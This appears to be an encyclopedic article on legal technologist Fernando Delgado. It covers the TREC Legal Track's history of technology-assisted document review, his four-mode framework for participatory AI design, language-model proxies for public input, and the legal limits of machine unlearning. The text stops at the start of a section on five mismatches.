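# Fernando Delgado on participatory AI design and the legal limits of machine unlearning

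## Fernando Delgado's career and his study of document-review AI

Fernando Delgado is a legal technologist and information scientist from the Chicago area. He builds AI tools for lawsuits and studies how the people an AI system affects can take part in designing it. He first trained in linguistics, earning a bachelor's and a master's degree from the University of Illinois. His 2026 profile in Chambers' directory of legal professionals, *Fernando Delgado*, lists no law degree.

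In 2005 Delgado joined H5, a San Francisco firm that searched company records for lawyers, and he spent more than a decade in the industry as a data scientist, team lead and manager. He then earned a doctorate in information science at Cornell University. His work from those years includes a history of document-review AI, the main subject here, and a framework that sorts participation in AI design into four modes by how much power participants have. He is also one of 37 authors of a paper on the limits of machine unlearning, a set of methods that aim to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned certain information.

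In 2022, Delgado joined Lighthouse, a company that handles document work for lawsuits and investigations, according to his staff-directory page on The Org, *Fernando Delgado*. He was still a doctoral candidate at the time. Lighthouse promoted him to senior director in August 2024, and a year later he was an executive director. The part of his Chambers profile that Lighthouse supplied gives his title as "Executive Director of AI Solutions", while The Org's own text describes him as leading "AI and analytics".

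### Discovery and technology-assisted review

Discovery is the stage of a US civil lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022) write in *An Uncommon Task* that discovery decides the outcome of most cases. Their example is the shareholder suit against the energy company Enron, where internal papers and emails found in discovery led to a $7.2 billion settlement fund.

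Lawyers traditionally reviewed documents by reading every one. Technology-assisted review leaves most of the sorting to machine learning. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and an algorithm learns which words, phrases and other features go with each label, then sorts the rest. A handful of litigators first encountered the technique in a research setting in 2008. Four years later it was in use on a real case, which is fast for a profession known for resisting outside expertise.

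*An Uncommon Task* attributes that speed to the Legal Track, an exercise that ran from 2006 to 2011 at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST hosts to test search technology. The paper draws on 102 documents (76 official records of the exercise and 26 outside publications) and seven interviews of about an hour each, from June and July 2021. The interviewees were coordinators, including everyone who had held that job for two rounds or more. These sources cover the organisers well, but they cover the competing teams and volunteer reviewers less fully, because those groups' views come only from what they wrote at the time.

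Delgado also took a marginal part in the exercise as part of H5's team in 2008 and 2009, as the paper discloses. He had no role in organising the track. *H5 at TREC 2008 Legal Interactive* (Hogan, Brassil and colleagues, 2008), H5's own account of its 2008 effort, lists six authors, and Delgado is not among them.

### From White House emails to a research exercise

In the US government's racketeering suit against the tobacco company Philip Morris, the company sent the government a request for documents that ran to 1,726 paragraphs. To answer it, the National Archives had to search about 20 million White House emails. Jason Baron, the Archives' director of litigation, used keywords such as "tobacco", "smoking" and "tar". The search returned 200,000 emails, which 25 lawyers and archivists read over six months.

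Many of the hits were irrelevant. Baron told the University Times, in *Electronic information explosion poses retrieval-effort challenge*, that a search for "TI", short for Tobacco Institute, also brought up the musical note, and "PMI", for Philip Morris Institute, brought up presidential management interns. He was more worried about the other 19.8 million emails. Nobody had time even to sample them, so nobody knew how many relevant ones the keywords had missed.

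Baron (2007), in *The TREC Legal Track*, recalls finding very little research on which search methods worked better for lawyers. In late 2004 he approached Ellen Voorhees, the NIST computer scientist who ran TREC. He also recruited Douglas Oard, a search researcher at the University of Maryland, and the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit legal think tank whose members could volunteer. Delgado and colleagues emphasize that a lawyer with a problem went looking for computer scientists. The more familiar pattern is a technologist looking for somewhere to apply a tool.

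The organisers needed documents that anyone could use, so they chose nearly seven million from earlier lawsuits by state attorneys general against the tobacco industry. These were letters, budgets, minutes, scientific articles and some email. Sedona members then invented five legal complaints, on matters such as insider trading and improper campaign contributions, and wrote document requests to go with them. They also acted out negotiations between opposing counsel over search terms. For a request about product logos at Californian events, the "defendant" proposed three terms that all had to appear in a document, and the "plaintiff" countered with a string that added synonyms for each.

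Six institutions entered in 2006, and 35 volunteers judged 32,738 documents for relevance. The judging was uneven from the start. One volunteer looked up "event" in a dictionary and decided it covered the America's Cup, speed skiing and an anti-smoking campaign.

### The Topic Authority

A person searching the internet is usually happy with a few good results, but a discovery request asks for all the relevant documents, and it is often vague about what "relevant" means. One request in the 2008 round sought documents on payments to foreign government officials, including bribes, but its text didn't make clear whether legitimate payments counted.

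In a real lawsuit, the senior lawyer on the case decides what counts as relevant and has to answer for the result. So in 2008 the organisers of the TREC Legal Track created the role of Topic Authority, a litigator who defined relevance for one request, answered the teams' questions about it and ruled on disputed labels. The rulebook, *TREC-2008 Legal Track Interactive Task* (2008), called for partner-level attorneys who had vouched in court for the completeness of a document production. Each team had to reproduce the Topic Authority's judgement across the whole collection.

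Each team could claim up to ten hours of the Authority's time per request. Teams could phone, email or send sample documents for a ruling, but they could not meet the Authority in person because that would have favoured teams with travel budgets. Authorities were not to share one team's clarifications with another. At the end, each team had to mark every document in the collection as relevant or not.

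Volunteers, mostly law students, then labelled a sample of documents under the Authority's written guidance. Teams could appeal a label that contradicted what the Authority had told them or was plainly inconsistent with another label. In 2008 they appealed 966 labels and won 762 of those appeals, according to the official report, *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008).

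H5 used 485 of its 600 minutes on a request about retail marketing of cigarettes, while the other teams averaged about an hour of their ten. H5 found an estimated 62% of the relevant documents, and the three other teams on that request found between 3% and 16%. The conversations may explain the gap, but this is one team on one request, and Oard and colleagues left open whether the others did worse because they got too little clarification or because their search methods were weaker. Bruce Hedin, one of the four coordinators who wrote the report, also worked at H5. The following year's Authorities thought the quality of a team's questions mattered more than the number of hours.

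### Recall, precision and the documents nobody found

The Legal Track scored teams on recall, the share of all relevant documents that a team finds, and precision, the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 relevant documents, and a team returns 12,000, of which 8,000 are relevant. Its recall is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%, and its precision is 8,000 out of 12,000, or 67%.

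In discovery, low recall means missing evidence and low precision means paying lawyers to read junk. The organisers ranked recall first, but a team can get perfect recall by returning everything, so they combined the two in an F measure, usually F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the team in the example, this comes to about 0.73. F1 is used because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. In 2008, the University of Pittsburgh's team had 80% precision but under 3% recall on the cigarette-marketing request. Its F1 was 0.05, whereas a plain average would have been more than 0.4.

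Computing recall requires knowing how many relevant documents exist, including those that nobody found. Search competitions usually pool whatever the teams return and treat everything else as irrelevant. In the example, if all the teams together found only 9,000 of the 10,000 relevant documents, the team's recall would be calculated as 8,000 out of 9,000, or 89%, instead of 80%. This method overstates every team's recall and leaves out the relevant documents that nobody found, which are the ones that worried Baron.

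The organisers therefore sampled the discard pile as well. On the cigarette-marketing request, 5.7 million documents appeared in nobody's results. Reviewers drew 1,625 of them, and 60 turned out to be relevant after appeals. Scaled up, that is more than 200,000 missed documents, roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones. Without this step H5's recall would have come out at around 85% instead of 62%. (Sixty documents is a small base for such an extrapolation, so the figures are rough.)

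### Flagrant errors, and what the courts made of them

The appeals also led senior litigators to check the work of ordinary document reviewers, which nobody had planned. In a joint report for the TREC Legal Track, the seven Topic Authorities of 2009 wrote that the reviewers' decisions "included many flagrant errors". Some of the Authorities came away less confident in human review. Until then, the profession had treated a lawyer reading every page as the standard for judging any machine.

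In 2008, the Authorities overturned roughly 6% of the labels after 762 successful appeals in a sample of about 13,300 readable documents. The error rate was at least that high, since teams appealed only where they noticed a conflict and had grounds.

Courts learned of the finding mainly through one article, Grossman and Cormack (2011), *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. The article compared five reviews from the 2009 round, one by H5 and four by the University of Waterloo, with the work of first-pass human reviewers on the same requests, using the Authorities' final rulings as the standard. The two teams did better, averaging 77% recall and 85% precision, and their people read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection.

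Judges had been waiting for such an article. In 2011 Andrew Peck, a federal judge in New York, wrote that if a party's use of the technology were challenged, he would care less about the science inside the "black box" than about whether it gave "reasonably high recall and high precision". In *Technology-Assisted Review* (2014), Burns counted at least eight reported decisions that had cited the article. An Irish High Court judgment also mentions it. Delgado and colleagues describe the article as the standard reference for litigants who needed scientific support.

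The evidence was narrower than that career suggests. Gordon Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry, and Maura Grossman had been a Topic Authority in both years, so neither came to the data as an outsider. The article also covers only two teams, both strong, which is enough to show that assisted review *can* beat manual review but provides little evidence about the average vendor. The teams' methods were quite different: Waterloo used machine learning, while H5 wrote many very narrow search queries that each caught a few documents. Both had skilled people who checked results and made corrections as they went.

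### Why the collaboration worked, and where it might not

Delgado and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the role-play format, in which litigators acted as clients and computer scientists as their contractors, evened out the difference in technical knowledge. Litigators could criticise how a team worked as well as its output. The 2009 Authorities, for example, complained that some teams had no plan for defining relevance and did not know what to ask. Second, the organisers refused to simplify the task. Each year they added complications from real practice, such as new complaints and, in 2009, a large set of Enron emails. Third, the idea came from the legal side and the two professions met as equals, so the researchers' interest in their methods did not override the lawyers' concerns.

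All three are plausible, but a single success can't show which of them mattered, or whether an exercise with the same features might have failed elsewhere. The paper's description of deep collaboration also doesn't quite fit the fact that most teams of computer scientists left hours unused. This surprised the 2009 Authorities enough that they suggested a compulsory minimum of contact.

The paper describes several limits on applying this lesson elsewhere. The exercise took years of work from many organisations, much of it unpaid, and most communities could not sustain that. Litigators and computer scientists also have similar prestige, unlike a welfare claimant and a software contractor. The law already had rules for a proper document review, which gave everyone a standard for judging the results. It is unclear how anyone would judge a simulation in a field without such rules. Finally, the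 participants were professionals, and the public-interest groups that might have spoken for ordinary plaintiffs and defendants took no part.

In a short summary of the work in *An Uncommon Task*, Delgado (2022) emphasizes institutions most. He warns that without their support, participation tends to become a series of isolated encounters with users.

### Practice at Lighthouse

Delgado now applies these ideas commercially at Lighthouse, his employer and the main source for this part of his work. Lighthouse credits him with leading the launch, in early 2023, of what it calls the industry's first operational generative AI tool for privilege logs. A privilege log lists the documents a party withholds as confidential, typically because they contain legal advice, with a short description of each. Lighthouse (2024) also says it developed another product, AI Privilege Review, with the law firm Cleary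 Gottlieb, a client. In the same statement, Delgado describes aligning AI with human values as "a social design-focused process" that brings in the relevant people from the start. Lighthouse (2025) later announced further tools for describing images, assigning documents to issues and checking the quality of reviews.

Both are company statements, and neither includes an error rate. The co-designers they mention are law-firm partners and clients. But a privilege log is largely for the opposing party, who uses it to decide whether to contest the other side's decision to withhold documents. Lighthouse's account of the design process does not mention the opposing party. The public was similarly absent from the Legal Track.

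Independent evidence on generative AI in document review is only starting to appear. The most informative test covers another company's product and a different task, identifying relevant documents. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. A generative tool from the software company Relativity reached 88% recall, against 64% for a managed review that used Relativity's older machine learning, but its precision was lower, at 29% against 39%. Relativity promotes the study in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, where it claims a roughly 98% cut in attorney review time.

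Grossman and Cormack, the pair behind the 2011 article, obtained the data and reached a cooler verdict. The two recall figures measure different things, as Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out. The 64% counts only documents that junior contract lawyers had also approved, and those lawyers rejected about a third of what the study's expert considered relevant. The 88% counts everything the generative tool flagged, with no human check. Put both tools under the same rule and the advantage disappears:

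| Rule for what counts as found | Generative tool, recall | Older machine learning, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers must also approve | 59.5% | 64% |
| The tool alone decides | 88% | 97% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the older tool had put forward 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. A third method is more telling. This decade-old learning protocol, trained on just 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels, roughly matched the generative tool and ran in seconds on ordinary hardware. Cormack and Grossman devised that protocol, so they have a stake in the result. The comparison also depends on one lawsuit and on 73 documents that a single expert marked as relevant. Still, the headline figures don't prove that generative AI had overtaken older methods.

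Courts seem ready to treat the new tools like earlier document-review software. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the court in the 2026 *Schulte* decision called Relativity's product "a form of technology-assisted review". The firm also reads the decision to mean that a party need not disclose detailed performance figures unless its opponent can point to a specific deficiency in the documents it produced. An opponent who wants to know the recall must therefore first find signs of missing documents, without access to the ones the review discarded.

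## A framework for judging participation, and what 80 AI projects showed

The Legal Track gave litigators real influence over how computer scientists built and judged their tools. Many other AI teams call their projects participatory, but the word can mean anything from an hour spent testing a screen layout to a community deciding what to build. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) set out a framework for distinguishing projects by how much say stakeholders (anyone who uses an AI system or is affected by it) get. They then apply it to 80 published projects.

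### Ranking the options or setting them

The authors drew their framework from nine traditions of involving people in decisions. Some come from technology design, such as user-centred design, the most common approach in industry. Others come from politics and social research, such as the theory of public deliberation. Three of the four authors sorted this literature by the questions each tradition addresses, even where the answers differ.

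Social choice theory and participatory design give very different answers. Social choice theory is the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. If a city wanted software to decide which families get housing help first, experts would draw up the candidate rules, a thousand residents would rank them, and a formula would combine the rankings. A resident who thought the city shouldn't use software at all would have no way to say so.

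Participatory design began in the Scandinavian labour movement and aims to give people a real say in technology that will affect them. In the housing example, designers and residents would meet in workshops, act out typical cases and build rough prototypes together. Residents could add rules that the experts had not considered, or argue that the real problem is the application form. But a workshop has room for far fewer people than a ranking exercise.

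### Four questions and four modes

The comparison left the authors with four questions to ask of any project:

- Why is participation needed? A team may expect a better product, or may believe that affected people have a right to a say.
- What is on the table? Participants may choose between fixed options, or help decide what the options are.
- Who is involved? A team may invite users, a random sample of the public, or people whom designers usually overlook.
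- What form does participation take? It may be a poll, a discussion or joint work on a prototype.

For each question, a project is placed on a scale of four modes, according to how much power participants have. If the city *consults* residents, they rank its rules. If it *includes* them, they also discuss the rules and weigh the trade-offs. If it *collaborates* with them, they draft rules for the city to choose from. If they *own* the process, they decide how it runs and what comes out of it.

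Delgado and colleagues present the modes as a way of describing projects. They do not say that every project should reach ownership, and they warn against judging a project by its mode alone. They advise teams to state how much power they are offering and to choose methods that fit.

The Legal Track shows how the grid works. The placement below is an illustration and does not come from the paper.

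| Question | What happened in the Legal Track | Closest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Why is participation needed? | A government lawyer wanted to know which search methods found the evidence, and took the problem to computer scientists | Own |
| What is on the table? | Litigators defined relevance and ruled on disputed labels, while the teams chose their own search methods | Collaborate |
| Who is involved? | The same lawyer helped recruit the organisers and volunteers, but ordinary plaintiffs and defendants took no part | Own for lawyers, nothing for the parties |
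| What form does it take? | Role-play, hours of phone calls, appeals and a joint report | Collaborate |

The result depends on who counts as a stakeholder. Litigators score highly, but a plaintiff whose case depends on a missing email had no say. The modes measure how much power the participants had, so only the third question identifies who was left out.

Other researchers have found the modes hard to apply consistently. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, sorted 37 projects by mode and listed the Legal Track under both "collaborate" and "own". They listed another project, which built tools for workers to audit the software that managed them, under three modes and also among eight projects that lacked documentation or did not fit the scale.

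Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, applied the modes to 59 papers that used imagined futures to study new technology. They counted 21 papers at "consult", 13 at "include", 17 at "collaborate" and 5 at "own", and found no participation in the other three. But they used their own definitions of the modes, so people who deliberate about fixed policy options count as consulted in their version and as included in the original. Such differences make counts from different studies hard to compare, so the grid works better as a checklist for one project than as a scale.

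### What the 80 projects let people decide

Delgado and colleagues searched computing and AI conferences for papers that used participatory methods to design an AI system. They found 80, in fields such as education, healthcare and content moderation. Two authors coded each paper against the framework and settled disagreements by discussion.

| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
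| Let participants shape the interface | 80 |
| Aimed to match the AI to participants' preferences or values | 52 |
| Let participants shape the model, for example its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Let participants shape the system's purpose | 8 |
| Let participants reject AI as a solution | 0 |
| Left the choice of participants to the project leads | 74 |
| Involved community members from start to finish | 3 |

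Of the 68 projects that asked participants for their preferences or values, 57 engaged them only once. None of the 80 asked participants early on how the participation should work. Delgado and coauthors conclude that most participatory AI consults people about details and leaves the main decisions to the team.

The zero in the table conflicts with Yang and Delgado's (2024) own summary of the paper, under the same title, which says 5% of the projects let stakeholders rule out AI. That would be four projects. The paper reports none and explains that these were AI projects by definition. If a community talked a team out of using AI, the team would have no AI system to write about, so the search could hardly have found such a case.

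Refusal may be rare in practice too. In an essay for the Technical University of Munich's AI ethics institute, Bondre argues that funders and institutions expect a technical product, which makes it hard to conclude that nothing should be built. In one of her examples, a Danish project on job placement, the data scientists assumed they would build a tool to profile individual jobseekers, while the caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within their own organisation.

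The sample also leaves out work published outside computing venues, as Delgado and his co-authors acknowledge. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) collected 131 projects, mainly from public, civic and humanitarian settings, and got quite different results. Communities led 39 of them, and only 6 were public consultations. Participants helped define the problem in 85, whereas they could shape the purpose in only 8 of Delgado's 80 projects.

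Part of that difference comes from the entry rules. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and excluded those that merely ran user tests. Both studies found that participants rarely worked on the model itself. They took part in model training in 16 of Mushkani's projects and in model development in 9, which is about as rare as the 8 in 80 in the other study. Mushkani also required each project to have an AI system, so that collection would also leave out cases where a community refused one.

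### Is a little participation better than none?

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had written papers in the sample. Many had wanted to give participants more power than they managed to. In companies, senior management set performance targets. University researchers had to publish quickly and find money for students. One interviewee who worked on social welfare pointed out that children were stakeholders too, but had no legal power to decide anything.

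Some of them defended modest efforts. One said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," and argued that this was still better than nothing. The authors reply that it can be worse than nothing. Participation is extractive when a team takes people's time and ideas for goals those people do not share. It is tokenistic when people appear to have a say but the balance of power stays the same. Superficial participation can also crowd out a more serious effort.

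The warning is fair, but the study can't show how often such harm occurs, because its authors interviewed researchers, not participants. Two hours spent fixing a confusing screen may do participants some good and no harm, unless the team then presents the whole system as the community's design.

Money and time explain much of the gap between ambition and practice, and Delgado had already proposed a remedy. In *A Community-Centered Research Agenda for AI Innovation Policy*, Delgado and Levy argue that US policy steers AI research towards defence, basic science and commercial products. The article is undated, but it cites an April 2021 White House budget request and discusses bills then before Congress. At the time, they write, only 13% of the National Science Foundation's research funding went to applied research.

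They want federal agencies to pay for teams of technical experts, domain experts and community members. These teams would study whether and how AI could help hospitals, city governments and social services, then design and test it there. Local staff would learn to maintain the systems, and the projects would leave a record of failures as well as successes. Delgado had proposed a national programme of this kind in January 2021.

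Maintaining the systems may be the hardest part. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, and in others the nonprofit had changed how it collected data. A grant that ends when the system is finished would not solve this problem.

### Stand-ins, mediators and models

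Teams short of time often use proxies, which are people or models that stand in for stakeholders. Delgado and colleagues describe three kinds.

Human stand-ins speak for a group they know or resemble. In one project, educators played children to help design how a robot should interact with them. In another, actors played patients for a health-counselling bot. But members of a group differ, and the people a team can easily recruit are often not the most marginalised.

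Design specialists mediate between stakeholders and engineers. They can explain a model's capabilities to participants, which many interviewees saw as essential. They also decide whom to invite and how everyone interacts, so they may give some people's views more weight and lose others along the way. An interviewee who worked on the technical side of one project said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all."

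A team can use a model trained on people's preferences in place of their votes. The team asks participants to choose between pairs of cases, trains the model on the answers and uses it to decide later cases. One interviewee used this method for a system that allocated resources. A participant might begin by favouring resources close to home, then start to weigh poverty and income after comparing more cases. A model trained on the early answers would still reflect the view that the participant had dropped.

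### Language models as participants

A proxy built with a language model can argue for a person as well as vote for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such proxies with 746 people in the United States. An AI agent interviewed each person about how to divide a budget between four AI-safety priorities, then argued for that person in a discussion with other agents. Each participant also joined a discussion directly, and separately gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone.

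On a ten-point scale, participants rated direct discussion 7.6, agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The reported headline figure is that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, which matches the questionnaire participants filled in after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% for the final side-by-side comparison and 40% for ratings given during the process. Agents did better on fairness, where their ratings did not differ significantly from those of direct discussion.

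The "direct" discussion put one person among four AI agents, so the experiment doesn't compare agents with a meeting of people. When the researchers asked about that choice, participants split evenly.

Anthis and colleagues also found a problem that the 2023 paper had not described. They ran 5,947 discussions in which agents spoke for simulated people. An agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes if that person had told it to write longer messages or to cooperate less. The underlying model mattered too, so influence could go to whoever writes the best instructions or has access to the most persuasive model.

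Outdated preferences are still a problem. Participants shifted 15.4 percentage points of their own budgets after a direct discussion, compared with 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. An agent that interviews someone only once, at the start, can't account for either change. The paper recommends using agents to extend human input, not replace it.

Other researchers skip the interview and have a language model play an invented person. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), an earlier paper led by Anthis, defends such simulations but quotes critics who think they "conflict with foundational values of work with human participants". In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared simulated participants with 30 real ones and found hints of bias and a lack of depth. They used GPT-4o, which was already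 old by then, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

Better models would not remove the critics' objection, because accurately predicting what people want still gives those people no power over the decision. Using simulated people to rehearse a study avoids this problem. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 researchers tried out their interview questions on simulated people before any fieldwork. They found gaps and hidden assumptions, but also saw a risk that the simulation would conceal weak questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a similar use, checking whether different demographic groups would understand a study's questions in the same way.

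### General-purpose models and public input

A general-purpose language model, which companies adapt for many different uses, lacks the fairly clear set of stakeholders that a tool for one hospital has. Yang and Delgado distinguish between taking part in the design of an application and shaping the underlying model or its training data, and they leave open whether participation can work for the model itself or its data. Bondre is more pessimistic, arguing that communities can hardly shape a model meant to suit everyone and that developers have little incentive to share control. Adapting a finished model to a community's needs may also leave the original biases in place.

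*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way around this. Groups would each train a model on their own data and priorities, and a larger system would combine the models. Contributors would help build the system itself, which few of the 80 projects allowed. However, the researchers tested the idea with models released as academic research, and a tenants' association would need money and technical help to contribute a model.

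AI developers have mostly asked the public about rules for their models' behaviour. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved Anthropic, participants suggested principles for a language model and voted on them. Letting participants suggest principles comes close to "collaborate". According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard set. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the project as a step towards more democratic AI. But *Crypto x AI* concludes that developers do not seem to have meaningfully adopted such methods.

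OpenAI's exercise was closer to "consult". Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. The company compared the answers with its Model Spec, which sets out its rules for model behaviour. It found broad agreement and changed some rules where people disagreed. OpenAI rebuilt the document around five values in October 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026), so the version in the survey is no longer current.

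Large exercises of this kind can also give too little weight to the people with most at stake. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) gives the example of forums that Meta ran with Stanford University for thousands of people around the world. One question was whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young admires the scale but finds the input abstract, and worries that it dilutes the concerns of the people a system affects most. She would start with the people most likely to be harmed, whose advice tends to be specific enough to act on.

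### Alignment as a design process

Delgado applies the same thinking to alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human values. In his 2024 statement for Lighthouse, he described alignment as a social process that involves the relevant people from the start, not "some abstract computational process." *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, supports part of this view, arguing that no model can be universally aligned and that collective input is essential.

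Delgado's contrast is too sharp, though. Collective Constitutional AI needed both the public's principles and a computational method for training a model to follow them. His statement also leaves open who the relevant people are, one of the four questions in his own framework.

A company could predict people's preferences accurately and build a system that satisfies them without giving them a say. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) therefore treats collective control as separate from alignment. Control depends on who takes part at which stage, which decisions are open to them and how their input affects the outcome. By that standard, the 52 of the 80 projects in Delgado's sample that aimed to match people's preferences or values were seeking alignment, and few of the 80 offered much control.

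## How machine unlearning works and where it falls short

Someone who had no say in building a model may still want their phone number removed from it. Machine unlearning methods aim to remove it, or at least to stop the model from producing it. The field grew largely out of the European right to erasure. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) counted 810 papers on unlearning up to early December 2024, more than half of them from that year.

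Cooper and colleagues argue that these methods can't, on their own, meet legal and policy expectations. They posted the paper in December 2024 and revised it in October 2025, and it appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Delgado is 26th of the 37 authors on the NeurIPS version, with Lighthouse as his affiliation. Solon Barocas, who worked with him on the history of the Legal Track, is also an author. Delgado does not appear to have published anything of his own on unlearning, so it is unknown how far he shares each of the group's arguments. Many of the authors worked at Google or Microsoft, companies that would benefit if regulators expected less of unlearning, though anyone can check the technical arguments.

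### Why a model is not a database

To delete Susan's phone number from a database, an engineer finds the row that contains it and erases it. A language model has no such row. During training, an algorithm processes batches of examples one after another, and with each batch it slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each adjustment starts from the result of all the earlier ones, so the effect of a sentence containing Susan's number ends up mixed with the effects of everything else in the training data, and nobody knows how to separate it out.

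The model also picks up latent information, which it can derive from patterns in the training data although no document states it. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, one document mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another gives her home city as Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Concepts such as "Spiderman" and skills such as mathematical reasoning are broader still, because they draw on a great many examples and have no clear boundaries.

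Researchers use "unlearning" for two goals. Removal means eliminating the effect of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Suppression means making a model, or the system around it, less likely to output certain content. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removal. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) would instead call the removal of specific examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for getting rid of a whole concept or behaviour.

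### Removing data from a model

The surest way to remove data from a model is to delete the data from the training set and train a new model from scratch, because the deleted examples can't influence a model that never saw them. Retraining a large language model is usually far too expensive to do for every deletion request.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the computation needed for retraining by splitting the training set into parts called shards. They train a separate model on each shard and combine the models' answers by vote. If someone asks for a deletion, the developer only has to retrain the model whose shard contains that person's data. The developer also saves copies of each model during training, so retraining can restart from the last copy made before the model saw the deleted example.

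Suppose there are 20 equal shards. One deletion means retraining on a twentieth of the data, a saving of 95%. Now suppose 20 requests arrive together, scattered at random. A given shard escapes any one request with probability 19/20, so it escapes all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

20 × (1 − 0.95^20) ≈ 13

The saving has fallen from 95% to 36%. With 60 requests, about 19 of the 20 shards need retraining, so the saving almost disappears. Bourtoule and colleagues also found that the gains disappeared at roughly three requests per shard. They thought this acceptable because, by the figures they cite, requests affect only about one data point in a million. But for a collection of a billion documents, that rate still means 1,000 requests, enough to affect all 20 shards if the developer handles them in one batch.

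Splitting the data also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less of it. On two simple tasks, the method was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduces this drop in accuracy, but then the method can't remove anything from that public data. A developer has to adopt the scheme before training, so it doesn't help with language models that already exist.

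### Approximate removal

Approximate methods adjust the parameters of the existing model so that it resembles one retrained without the unwanted data. The usual definition makes "resembles" precise. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Retraining without F gives the model A(D∖F), and unlearning gives U(A(D), F, D). The procedure U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible parameter values,

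Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped.

The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data, in different random orders, end with different parameters. Every outcome must be nearly as likely after unlearning as after retraining. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome that retraining produces 20% of the time must occur between about 18% and 22% of the time after unlearning. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that retraining from scratch meets the standard perfectly, with both numbers at zero.

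Determining ε is difficult. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on a NeurIPS competition, nobody can derive it from theory for most approximate methods, so the organisers fixed δ and estimated ε by experiment. For a large language model, a good estimate would require retraining the model many times, which the method was supposed to avoid.

The definition also requires less than most people would expect. If a model retrained without Susan's documents could still answer a question about her from other sources, a perfectly unlearned model should answer it too. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that the aim is to remove only the knowledge added by training on the chosen examples.

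### Suppression, and how researchers test it

Most unlearning methods for generative AI aim to suppress information. A developer can train the model further so that it answers "I don't know" or assigns a lower probability to particular answers. Model editing overwrites a specific association, such as the link between a person and a fact. Filters block certain prompts or answers without changing the model's parameters.

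These methods are much cheaper than retraining, and they can target a concept as well as particular documents. None guarantees that the content will never appear. Filters are also part of the system around the model, so they offer no protection when a developer publishes the model's parameters.

Researchers typically test suppression by asking about the target and counting how often the model fails to give the original answer. Yoon and colleagues object that this rewards silence. A retrained model would still get some answers partly right from general knowledge, whereas a model that refuses every question earns top marks while resembling the retrained model less. They examined four leading benchmarks:

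| Benchmark | What it measures | Uses a retrained model as the yardstick? |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | How closely the model's preference for right over wrong answers matches a retrained model's | Yes, but some later studies omit it |
| MUSE | Six criteria, including memorised text, memorised facts and privacy leakage | For privacy leakage, but not for memorised text or facts |
| RWKU | How well suppression of real-world knowledge survives varied questioning | No |
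| WMDP | Accuracy on questions related to biological, chemical and cyber hazards | No |

WMDP's multiple-choice format is a further weakness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options, so a model could do fairly well without knowing any biology. They fixed this by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. But as Cooper and colleagues note, a multiple-choice test still can't show what a model would do in an open-ended conversation where the user supplies some of the facts.

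### Five mismatches

The 2024 version of the paper set out four mismatches between what unlearning does and what people want from it, and the revised version has five.

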